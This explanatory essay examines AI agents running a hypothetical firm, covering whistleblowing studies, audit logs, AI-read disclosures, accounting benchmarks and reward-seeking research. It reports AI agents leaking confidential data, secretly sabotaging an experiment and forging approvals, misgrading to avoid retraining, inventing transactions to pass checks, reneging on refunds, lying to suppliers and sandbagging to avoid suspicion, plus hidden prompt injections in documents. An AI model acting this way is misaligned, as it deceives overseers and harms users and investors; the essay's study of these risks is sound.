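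In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result after its leaders dismiss an agent's concerns. Agents leaked confidential information to outsiders in only 9 of 260 runs. In one separate run, a Claude Opus 4.5 agent whose outside emails were blocked gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher and helped word the question that the researcher posted to people at other labs. Pellworth has no junior staff left to post such a question. Lynch and colleagues were searching for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so these rates do not predict how often agents would leak information at a real company. They do show that nobody can count on today's agents to report misconduct as a conscientious clerk would.

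AI developers mostly do not want their models to report people to outsiders. Under the OpenAI rules that Lynch and colleagues quote, models should not act as enforcers of the law, such as by whistleblowing. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. A leak uses private information and cannot be undone, and a mistaken one can put an innocent user in legal danger. Keluskar and colleagues add that companies face unpredictable liability if they cannot tell in advance what their agents will do.

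These are good reasons not to let an agent email a regulator whenever it sees fit. They apply less if the company agrees in advance that its agents may send concerns to its auditor, who can check them before anyone acts. In the example of 1,000 companies, the auditors would look into 38 reports and find 13 frauds, which might well be worth the effort.

A bigger problem is that the company chooses its agents. A dishonest finance chief could never have tested 600 employees to see who would report fraud, but could run several models through a hundred fake frauds and buy one that doesn't report them. Keluskar and colleagues also tested versions of four models with their safety refusals removed. In the wrongdoing runs, the rate of outside contact fell from 27.5% to 0.3% for a Mistral model and from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma, but barely changed for a Llama model. Pellworth's staff also provided many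 separate chances of a tip. Copies of one model probably provide fewer, although GPT-5.5's mixed behaviour suggests that they would not all act the same way.

Outside observers may matter more for AI agents than for staff. Earlier experiments suggested that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more readily than they ask other people, and that the agents comply more often. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues used a game in which false reports of dice rolls could cost a charity money, and concluded that third parties who blow the whistle can limit the harm.

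### What a complete log would add

Employees also serve as witnesses, but logs may be better ones. If an agent gives the dairy 120 days to pay, a log can preserve every document the agent read, every message it sent and every draft it discarded, with exact times. Two years later, a credit manager would remember little of this and might hold some of it back to protect their job. A log also covers the thousands of routine sales that no one would remember, so an investigator can compare suspicious sales with normal ones.

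But the company usually controls the log, sometimes together with the developer that hosts the model. In the ACFE sample, people altered electronic records in 28% of cases and deleted or withheld them in 17%. Agents can also tamper with records. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI lab and secretly replaced a key input with zeros. The run's logs looked normal, and the agent reported that the run had completed successfully. In a different simulation, it forged a manager's name as the approver of its own changes. A log is much stronger evidence if someone outside the company receives a copy in real time that the agents cannot edit.

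Questioning an agent can also help. When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved version of the input, Gemini admitted replacing it. It later said that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". An auditor could question Pellworth's agents too, but would have to know which questions to ask.

Even a complete and accurate log of an agent's actions may not show why it took them, such as whether it gave the dairy 120 days to pay as a reward for loyalty or to pad this year's sales. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can be incriminating. Before replacing the input, Gemini wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly". But Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what led to the action. The reason may also be spread over several agents, if one sets a sales target, another relaxes credit to meet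 it and a third records the sale.

An investigator can rerun an AI agent's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person's. Lynch and colleagues did this with models that were grading whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct grade was always "non-compliant". When told that this grade would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74.4% of the time. When told instead that the opposite grade would be penalised, it did so 3.3% of the time. The material to be graded was identical, so the difference came from the consequences the model was told to expect.

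An investigator could likewise tell Pellworth's agent that the company had already met its profit target, and see whether it still offered the dairy 120 days. If it offered 30 days in most reruns, the target was probably the reason for the 120-day offer. The investigator would need the original inputs and the exact version of the model, which its developer may have retired. The rerun would also have to look like real work to the agent. In 12 of 20 runs at the simulated AI lab, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test.

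## What happens to company disclosures when machines write and read them?

Few investors will question Pellworth's agents or search their logs. Most rely instead on its disclosures, meaning whatever it files or publishes for outsiders. Software was reading company disclosures long before agents could write them.

### Machine readership

The SEC publishes company filings on its EDGAR website, and for years it also released a log of every download. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2023) uses the log to measure machine readership, the reading of filings by software. The paper counts an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and adds the requests that the log attributed to web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports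 rose from 360,861 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to about 165 million in 2016 (78%).

This count is an upper limit, since a downloaded report may not be read. But half of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds that use computer models to trade, such as Two Sigma and Citadel. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which usually happens when dealers fear that the other side knows more than they do.

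The study's log data end before language models could read a whole annual report, so evidence of more recent use comes from surveys. In May 2026 the Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents auditors, and KRC Research questioned 100 investors at institutions managing at least $500 million. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) reports that 41% used AI to analyse annual and quarterly reports often or all the time, and 14% never did. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* adds that 83% expected to use AI more in their research over the next two years. But the Center for Audit Quality reports that 40% gave AI a limited role or none in their decisions.

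### The wrong words

Early reading software mostly counted words. To judge whether a report was gloomy, it used a list of negative words from a Harvard psychological dictionary. The list worked badly for company reports. "Liability", for example, sounds bad in ordinary English but in accounts just means something the company owes. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald showed that almost three-quarters of the words on the Harvard list are not usually negative in finance, and published their own list. Investment firms and academics soon built it into their software.

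The new list created a natural experiment because it changed which words the software penalised without changing the events that companies had to report or how people felt about the words. If companies were writing for software, those with the most machine readers should have begun avoiding the newly listed words after 2011.

Cao and colleagues found that the use of negative words followed the same trend at companies with many machine readers and companies with few until 2011, and then diverged. From then on, an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a further fall of about 0.1 negative words per 100, compared with an average of 1.63. If Pellworth's annual report runs to 40,000 words, that is about 40 fewer negative words out of 650. Use of the Harvard words did not fall in the same way. This is the best evidence that companies were responding to software,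 because companies that simply had better news would probably have used fewer negative words of both kinds.

Companies cut back most on words such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". The ten words with the steepest falls became 10% to 35% less common. This comparison is weaker because companies may also have had fewer misstatements to report after 2011.

In a later version of the study, Cao and co-authors add a second event, the arrival in 2018 of BERT, an early language model. They also find a stronger effect at companies with more to gain from a better tone, such as those that need outside finance, and at companies with less to lose, such as those unlikely to be sued. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to restrain some managers, but it is unclear what would restrain an AI agent.

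### Writing for language models

Replacing "declined" with "softened" may fool software that counts words, but a language model will usually understand both. Other tricks still work, such as moving bad news to the middle of a long document, where some models pay less attention. Bradford Levy, who studies AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago, asks students to make AI models view a company's annual report more favourably by moving paragraphs around without changing the content. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), which describes the exercise, also reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI is more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, but it does not name them or estimate how many there are.

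Companies can get advice on writing for AI. DFIN (2026), which sells filing services, recommends using the same name for a business segment throughout, so that AI summaries do not leave anything out. That would help any reader. The public relations site Everything-PR tells companies to write the line they want the model to repeat, then use it in the press release, the script and the filing. That would instead help the company choose what readers remember. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) reports on an academic study in which annual reports published as web pages influenced AI answers more than PDFs did.

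A company can also respond by disclosing less. The accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu has presented a theory of why in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*. Suppose Pellworth expects a mediocre year and can choose whether to publish a profit forecast. In the theory, human investors sometimes miss a forecast but don't imagine one. AI readers never miss a forecast, but when a company stays silent they sometimes mistake unrelated information for one. If Pellworth stays silent, an AI reader may therefore credit it with a forecast as good as those of stronger companies. Investors know this can happen, so they trust real forecasts less too. Both effects make silence more attractive.

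The paper tests the theory by comparing companies before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds, who were probably more likely to use AI, cut back on forecasts relative to other companies by 19.8% of the average rate. Share prices absorbed news faster, but Bertomeu found no clear increase in the total information they reflected.

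The companies that technical analysts follow may differ in other ways, though. For instance, AI may have made their businesses harder to predict, which would also discourage forecasts. The data end in 2023, when ChatGPT often invented forecasts or missed real ones. Newer models invent less when given the document. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, asked a model about risk disclosures that were not in the filings it was given, and it never reported finding one. If false readings were the main reason companies withheld forecasts, companies should have become more willing to publish them since 2023, which researchers could check.

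### How much of the text AI writes

ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise now have AI write the first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit, according to *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). The Controllers Council notes that US companies are not specifically required to disclose whether AI helped compile a financial report. Researchers therefore have to estimate from the wording how much of the text AI wrote.

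Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. On Newswire, a distribution service, AI had written or substantially changed an estimated 24.3% of the text by December 2023. On PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger companies, the estimate was 16.4%. Both estimates then stayed level through September 2024.

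The method estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying each document. For example, suppose "underscores" appears in 1% of the sentences people write and 5% of the sentences AI writes. If it appears in 2% of this month's sentences, AI probably wrote a quarter of them, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The real method combines evidence from many words.

Such estimates can be wrong in either direction. The method found 2–3% AI text in press releases published before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of this must have been false positives. People may also pick up words from AI, which would make the estimate too high. Newer models may no longer use the words that identified older ones, which would make it too low. Liang and colleagues suggest this as one reason the figures stopped rising, so the plateau is poor evidence that companies stopped adopting AI, and the share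 today is probably higher.

Filings seem to contain less AI text than press releases. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites an estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5% of new text across several types of disclosure in 2024. Giulia Redigolo of Esade, a Spanish business school, and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US filings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* reports that AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT appeared. This rise may be small in absolute terms. AI wrote hardly any filings before ChatGPT, so most of the sentences flagged in that period must have been false positives. If the detector had flagged 3% of sentences then, a 38% rise would bring the figure to only about 4.1%.

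### Whether AI-written text informs investors

Redigolo and Marcarini found that risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After companies filed these sections, investors traded less, and prices moved less and took longer to reflect new information. Professional investors can use other sources to make up for a vague risk section, but Esade warns that amateurs are more likely to take it at face value.

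*More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, in which managers present results and take questions from analysts. More AI-generated language was associated with larger share price responses, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and more accurate analyst forecasts. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors tended to use less of it. The benefits were greatest when the chief executive's own way of speaking was unclear.

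Both findings could be right, because the two kinds of text have different purposes. A chief executive on a call usually wants people to understand the company's results, and AI can clarify a muddled explanation. Companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a smooth but generic paragraph may be good enough for them. Another possible explanation is that companies with little new to report leave their risk sections to AI, in which case investors would have reacted weakly whoever wrote the text. *More Than Human* uses statistical methods designed to rule out this kind of explanation, and concludes that AI language did make the calls more informative.

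Irons found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks on the calls after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but not in their answers to questions. Listeners could still learn what a manager knew from live answers. But at Pellworth, agents could draft a reply within seconds of hearing the question, and the finance chief would only have to read it out.

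### How the feedback loop works

Once AI both writes and reads disclosures, each side can adapt to the other. Suppose an investor follows 100 companies, 20 of which are in trouble. The investor's software flags any report in which more than 2% of the words are negative. At first, it flags 16 of the 20 troubled companies and 8 of the 80 sound ones.

The companies then learn what the software rewards, perhaps by reading about the word list, noticing how share prices respond, or running drafts through similar software. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments already test drafts this way. Suppose that, of the companies the software would flag, 12 of the 16 troubled ones and 4 of the 8 sound ones reword their reports to stay under 2%.

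| | Troubled companies flagged | Sound companies flagged | Chance that an unflagged company is in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewording | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 4 in 76, or 5% |
| After rewording | 4 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 16 in 92, or 17% |

The companies are in the same condition as before, but a clean result from the software is now much weaker evidence that a company is sound. An investor who has not noticed the change will trust 16 troubled companies instead of 4.

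Eventually some of these companies fail, and the investor retrains the software on the new reports. The retrained software might flag vague explanations of why cash fell, because troubled companies now give them. Companies then learn to give precise-sounding explanations, and the cycle repeats.

Companies can get feedback faster than investors. An investor may wait a year or more to learn which companies were in trouble, while a company with access to the same model can test a new draft in minutes. Pellworth's agents could test a thousand drafts overnight. This could become a small version of the appeasement in Critch's story even if nobody told the agents to deceive anyone.

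Only the first half of this loop has good evidence. The word-list study shows that companies changed their language, but it doesn't measure how well the software predicted trouble afterward. Researchers could test the second half by checking whether negative words became a worse predictor of losses and lawsuits after 2011, especially at companies with many machine readers.

### When the loop improves disclosure

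Adapting disclosures to machine readers does no harm if the easiest way to get a favorable reading is to publish something useful. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily, for instance by marking clearly where a table begins and what its columns contain. This formatting makes the figures easier to compare without hiding anything.

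Software can also catch evasions that people miss, because a person rarely has time to compare this year's report with the last five line by line. In the survey that Dunshee describes, 47% of investors used AI to compare a company's filings over time, and 48% used it to look for inconsistencies between the text and the figures. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to separate boilerplate from substance in the AI disclosures of 9,821 British annual reports.

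Suppose Pellworth's report describes demand as strong, but its customers now take 70 days to pay instead of 40. An analyst covering 60 companies might miss this. Software that checks every company would detect it, and would also detect if Pellworth had dropped last year's sentence about how few customers pay late. Rewording the report would not hide the delay, because the payment times come from the audited accounts. Falsifying the accounts would be a crime that an auditor might catch, so Pellworth would do better to explain why customers are paying later.

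The loop between machine writers and machine readers is most likely to help when readers check the text against something the writer cannot easily change, such as audited figures, past filings or what competitors report. Readers can also keep their questions private, because a company can test its drafts on a public model but not against questions it hasn't seen. Levy's students have to undo the bias that their classmates introduced, and one simple defence is to give the model each section separately, so that no part of the report is in the middle.

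### Text that only machines see

A writer can also hide instructions to AI from human readers, for example in white letters on a white page or in extremely small type. Software that extracts the text passes these instructions to the language model with the rest of the document, and the model may follow them instead of treating them as part of the content. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting such text, describes a growing trend of authors hiding it in documents.

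People have hidden instructions to AI systems in several kinds of document. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* relays a report of 17 papers that contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court penalised two lawyers for hidden text aimed at the court's AI system, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August a Connecticut judge sanctioned a self-represented plaintiff for hiding instructions that told any AI to agree with the plaintiff's arguments. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say this is apparently the first such decision about an attack on a US court. The case closest to company reporting is in Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, which describes hidden instructions in a report on tokenized deposits (bank deposits recorded on a blockchain).

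None of these documents was a company's regulatory filing. A listed company that hid text in a filing would take a large risk, because its filings stay public for years, its executives sign them, and the hidden text would be strong evidence that someone meant to mislead investors. Hidden text is also easy to find once someone looks for it. Turrin recommends comparing the text in the file with what appears on screen or in print, and software can do this for every filing.

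The risk is greater when trading is automatic. Some funds trade within seconds of a filing, so hidden text could move a share price before anyone checked. The judge in Connecticut discovered the instructions only after noticing odd white space in the printed documents. If agents prepared, audited and read Pellworth's report, it might never be printed.

### What an AI summary leaves out

An investor who reads only an AI's summary depends on the AI to pick out what matters. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), a paper since withdrawn, had seemed to be good evidence that AI could do this. It reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained share price movements better than the originals did. It also found, according to Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school, that the disclosures were padded by about 70%. The researchers withdrew the paper in October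 2025 because a co-author had tried and failed to reproduce its main results, so neither finding should now count as evidence.

Liu and Liu tested whether a model that can find a fact in a filing also uses it. They took the filings of 12 US companies and wrote a risk disclosure for each, such as a settlement payment or a limit in a loan agreement. They asked the model for an investment judgement with the disclosure included, and again with neutral text of the same length in its place. The difference between the two judgements measured the disclosure's influence. They then added unrelated text to lengthen the filing from 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 128,000.

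In the shortest version, the disclosure raised the model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was too small to distinguish from that of inserting neutral text. Yet when asked directly about the disclosure, the model found it in all 12 of the longest filings. In an exploratory test on 20 real disclosures in complete annual reports, the model also found every one, but removing them made almost no difference to its judgement.

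Larger models did better with long filings. At full length, the disclosure still shifted the judgement of the largest freely downloadable model by 3.4 points, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Giving a model more time to reason did not help, and summarising the filing first made the problem worse. When the software split a filing into chunks, took notes on each and judged the filing from the notes, the disclosure had no influence even in the 2,000-token version, because the notes had left it out.

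The best remedy was to extract the key facts about the disclosure and place them just before the question, with the full filing still available. This raised the disclosure's influence in the full-length filing to 8.5 points, more than twice its influence in the short filing. Whoever chooses the facts therefore partly decides how much a risk counts, and has to know which risk to look for.

This could easily matter at Pellworth, whose bank loan depends on a profit of at least $20 million. A summary might report sales of $400 million, profit of $20 million and steady demand, but leave out the loan condition. An investor who asked whether any loan depended on profit would probably get a correct answer, but one who read only the summary would have no reason to ask. That investor would still learn the main figures, which an auditor has checked, and whatever the company repeated most often.

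These results also bear on a dispute about how long filings should be. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering cutting back what companies must disclose about risks and executive pay. Levy told Bloomberg Government that AI makes the length of filings increasingly unimportant, and the shareholder advocate Andrew Behar said the SEC seemed to be suppressing information just as investors became able to handle more of it. Liu and Liu's experiment gives the SEC some support, since unrelated text weakened the influence of an important fact on a machine as well. But a rule that cut whole categories of risk could remove important facts along with the padding. Investors would then have no way to recover facts that they could have found in a longer filing by asking better questions.

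Summaries could also make investors miss the same things. When a hundred analysts read Pellworth's report, one of them may notice the loan condition and sell, and the share price starts to reflect it. If a hundred funds use the same model with similar instructions, they may all overlook the condition. They may also not realise how much they are missing. Liu and Liu cite an experiment by Croom in which using an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgement.

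## Can AI agents keep accounts that outsiders can rely on?

An investor who uses software to read Pellworth's annual report still depends on figures from books that agents keep. An agent may make an honest error, such as booking a repair as new equipment because it misread the invoice. Or it may misreport, which here means recording or telling someone something false because it benefits from the falsehood, for example by passing a check or showing a higher profit.

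The difference between honest errors and misreporting matters to an auditor. Honest errors occur wherever the work is hard, so a random sample of entries gives a fair idea of how common they are, but misreporting tends to occur where the agent expects nobody to look. Researchers can't observe an agent's intentions directly, but they can test whether its false statements depend on what it expects to gain from them.

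### A year of books at a real company

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test in which AI models closed the books every month for a year at a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Closing the books means comparing the month's entries with bank statements and other records, adding missing entries and finalizing the totals. The test treated a human accountant's balances as correct.

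In an experiment reported in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month, but more than 15% out by the end, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category or recorded them before understanding the source data. They struggled to undo these mistakes and eventually stopped trying.

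Agents fail in this way at other long tasks too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an early wrong assumption stays in an agent's working material, where later steps treat it as correct. The finished work can then be internally consistent but wrong. As the task gets longer, agents increasingly patch the latest problem instead of rechecking their initial assumptions.

The models Penrose tested are now several generations old. Their results still show how errors build up, but they are a poor guide to how many errors today's agents make.

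### How a 1% error becomes 12.7%

Suppose Pellworth has $50 million of pumps in stock. Each month its agents work out the new stock figure from the previous one and overstate it by 1%. If nobody corrects this, after a year the books show:

$50 million × 1.01¹² = $56.3 million

That is 12.7% too high. Overstating the stock understates the cost of the pumps sold, so Pellworth would report a profit of about $26.3 million instead of $20 million. The error would exceed the auditor's $1 million threshold in the second month. A steady error of about 1.2% a month would be enough to produce the 15% gap in AccountingBench, even if the models never got worse at the work.

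This calculation assumes that every error goes in the same direction. If monthly errors were equally likely to be up or down, they would partly cancel out, and the typical gap after a year would be about 3.5%. Errors made by a group of clerks with different habits would probably cancel out more than errors made by copies of one model.

It also assumes that nobody counts the pumps. Counting them every three months and correcting the books would keep the error from ever exceeding about 3%, or $1.5 million. Halving the agents' monthly error to 0.5% without any counts would leave the books off by 6.2% after a year. So regular warehouse counts may be worth more to Pellworth's investors than a better model.

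### What current models get right

Models have improved quickly at short accounting tasks. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* tests them on 101 invented tasks in areas such as invoices, bank reconciliation and month-end close. DualEntry sells accounting software and so benefits from interest in AI accounting, but it scores answers by fixed rules that anyone can follow.

In April 2026 the best model on the accounting benchmark was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 79.2% overall, 92% on routine entries and only 50% on month-end close (Nestares, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*). By August the top score was 84.2% (Abaza, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*). In October Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.1% overall and 83.3% on month-end close, where Kimi K3 scored 91.7%. The large gap between routine work and month-end close has therefore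 mostly disappeared, at least for the best models on this test. The trend is approximate, because there are only 12 month-end tasks and DualEntry warns against combining results from different versions of the benchmark.

The tasks are also much simpler than a real close. In one, customers owe a company $250,000, the company expects to lose 3% of that, and it has already set aside $4,500. The model has to work out that it should set aside another $3,000. The question gives the 3% rate, whereas at Pellworth the hard part would be deciding whether that rate was right.

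*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks. Accounting experts helped build ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month, with dozens of spreadsheets, contracts and bank statements. The agent gets a short request like one a manager might send and has to find the relevant files itself. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks every model failed every attempt.

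By November, Gemini 4 Argon again had the top score, at 71.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Even the best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

Mercor's commercial interests differ from DualEntry's. It sells data for training AI, so it gains when models have room to improve. Benchek and colleagues also chose tasks that three earlier models had done badly on, and left out any that required asking a person a question. An ordinary month at Pellworth would contain far more easy work. Both benchmarks show that an agent can do most of a job well and still leave a mistake in the finished accounts, but neither measures what share of a real company's entries an agent would get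 wrong.

### The right amount in the wrong account

AI agents now struggle more with reasoning than with arithmetic. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models and traced most of them to faulty reasoning about documents the model had already found, and none to misuse of the software. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

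In another task, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as its own expense instead of as costs paid on a client's behalf. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's two records of client costs, found a zero balance in both, and reported that they agreed. It treated the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting, although the fees were missing from the account. It had also never opened the document that explained how the firm should record the fees.

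Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, found a similar weakness using entries from real ledgers. They took 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations and asked 12 models to reproduce the organisations' own entries. On each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time, but the account at the centre of the decision matched only 56.3% of the time. The models had a median of 569 accounts to choose from.

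Some of those mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched what the organisation had posted, and companies have treated crypto assets in very different ways. But the choice of account matters a lot to investors, and a bank statement can't show whether the choice was right. Suppose Pellworth pays $2 million for repairs, and its agents record the payment as new machinery and spread the cost over ten years. The amount matches the bank's records, but this year's profit is $1.8 million too high. WorldCom's managers did much the same thing on purpose with billions of dollars of network costs. An auditor who found such an entry at Pellworth could not tell from the books alone whether it was a mistake or fraud.

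Companies can prevent some errors with ordinary software. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarises a test called FinBalance, in which models often reported balance sheets that did not match their own entries. Accounting software already calculates totals from the entries, so Pellworth could avoid this problem by never letting a model write them.

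### How people compare

Most of these benchmarks cannot show whether people would do better. AccountingBench treated the accountant's balances as correct, and the experts' answers in APEX-Accounting score 100% by design. Professional exams are no substitute because GPT-4 averaged about 85% on four of them in 2023, long before models could manage a month-end close, as Benchek and colleagues note.

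Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compares how accurately leading models and outsourced accountants categorized 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The models did better, but Digits sells an AI accounting system, which it entered in the same test. Even so, models seem to have improved a lot since 2025. Public Accountant reports that in an earlier Digits test, no general-purpose model got more than 70% of transactions right.

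Accountants who work with AI also seem to do well. Choi and Xie found that accountants using AI software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail, according to MIT Sloan. Public Accountant reports that quality did not fall. But these accountants could catch the software's mistakes, and Pellworth no longer employs any accountants.

Published accounts give another measure of human error. About 14% of the former Arthur Andersen clients that Dyck and colleagues studied had to correct their accounts, though that figure includes fraud as well as mistakes. It also reflects only errors that the company's own reviews and an audit missed, whereas the benchmarks count errors before any review. A fair comparison would apply the same controls and audit to the work of agents and people, then count the remaining errors.

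### Entries invented to pass a check

AccountingBench also produced evidence of misreporting. Its models had to pass reconciliation checks, which compare the books with outside records such as bank statements, and they kept passing even when badly confused. According to Penrose, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, models could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to.

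Human bookkeepers also use plugs, which are entries that exist only to make two totals agree, and one commenter described this as very common. Another noticed that a few of the models gave up instead of ignoring their instructions, and preferred those models for this kind of work. A finance chief can see from an unfinished reconciliation that something is wrong, which a plug would hide.

Suppose Pellworth's ledger shows $1.2 million more cash than its bank does. An agent could make the December reconciliation pass by attributing the difference to an invented customer payment that has not reached the bank yet. An auditor could expose the invention by looking for the payment in January's bank statement, because the agent cannot make the money arrive.

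A passed check is weaker evidence when the agent that has to pass it can also create entries. Pellworth could require a document from outside the company for every entry, or give the check to an agent that cannot post entries. It could also let agents report an unexplained difference without failing the task. Agents would then have less reason to invent an entry, though they might also give up too easily.

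### Misleading customers and suppliers

An agent that runs a business can mislead more people. Andon Labs, the start-up behind Andon Market, also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes what Claude Opus 4.6 did when Andon Labs told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model earned more than any previous model. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money, and it falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them.

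Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, though its instruction encouraged ruthlessness. The customers and suppliers were simulated. The refund is more worrying for anyone reading the accounts, because a company owes any refund it has promised, and an agent that never intends to pay has a reason to leave the debt out of the books.

Agents sometimes make false statements that bring them no obvious benefit. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. These look like honest errors, since they could only hurt the shop.

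The shop's finances improved in a later phase, which used newer models and better tools. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline on the shopkeeper, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently far more often than it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, which is a reason to doubt the value of Pellworth's rule that two agents must approve any large customer debt.

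### Pleasing the grader

An agent might invent an entry to pass a check because of how its developer trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

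In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

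Both copies then faced the same test. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

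The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had become much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted, even when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The gap is more informative than the individual rates because the documents contained so much about honesty that they may have made both copies more honest.

In a second test, which was closer to accounting, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, beliefs about the grader affected the early version only slightly and the late version strongly.

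Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the preference that the documents attributed to the grader over those attributed to users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that the version from late in training had simply become better at absorbing documents.

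Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards its grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by altering the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

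More recent models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An accountant who invents sales but keeps the growth rate believable is avoiding suspicion in the same way.

### When the grader is an auditor

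These results suggest what could go wrong if agents were rewarded for passing audits. Suppose a developer trains bookkeeping agents in simulated companies and rewards them for high profits and a clean audit opinion. If the simulated auditors compare every sale with a delivery note but rarely question estimates of bad debts, the agents may learn to record sales accurately but understate bad debts, and still receive clean opinions.

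The study does not prove that this would happen. None of its models kept books, most tasks were short pieces of coding, and the trend over training comes from a single run. The models also lacked the safety training that developers give released models. Real audits happen once a year, far too rarely to train a model on, so the danger would come mainly from training on simulated audits or on frequent automated checks like those in AccountingBench.

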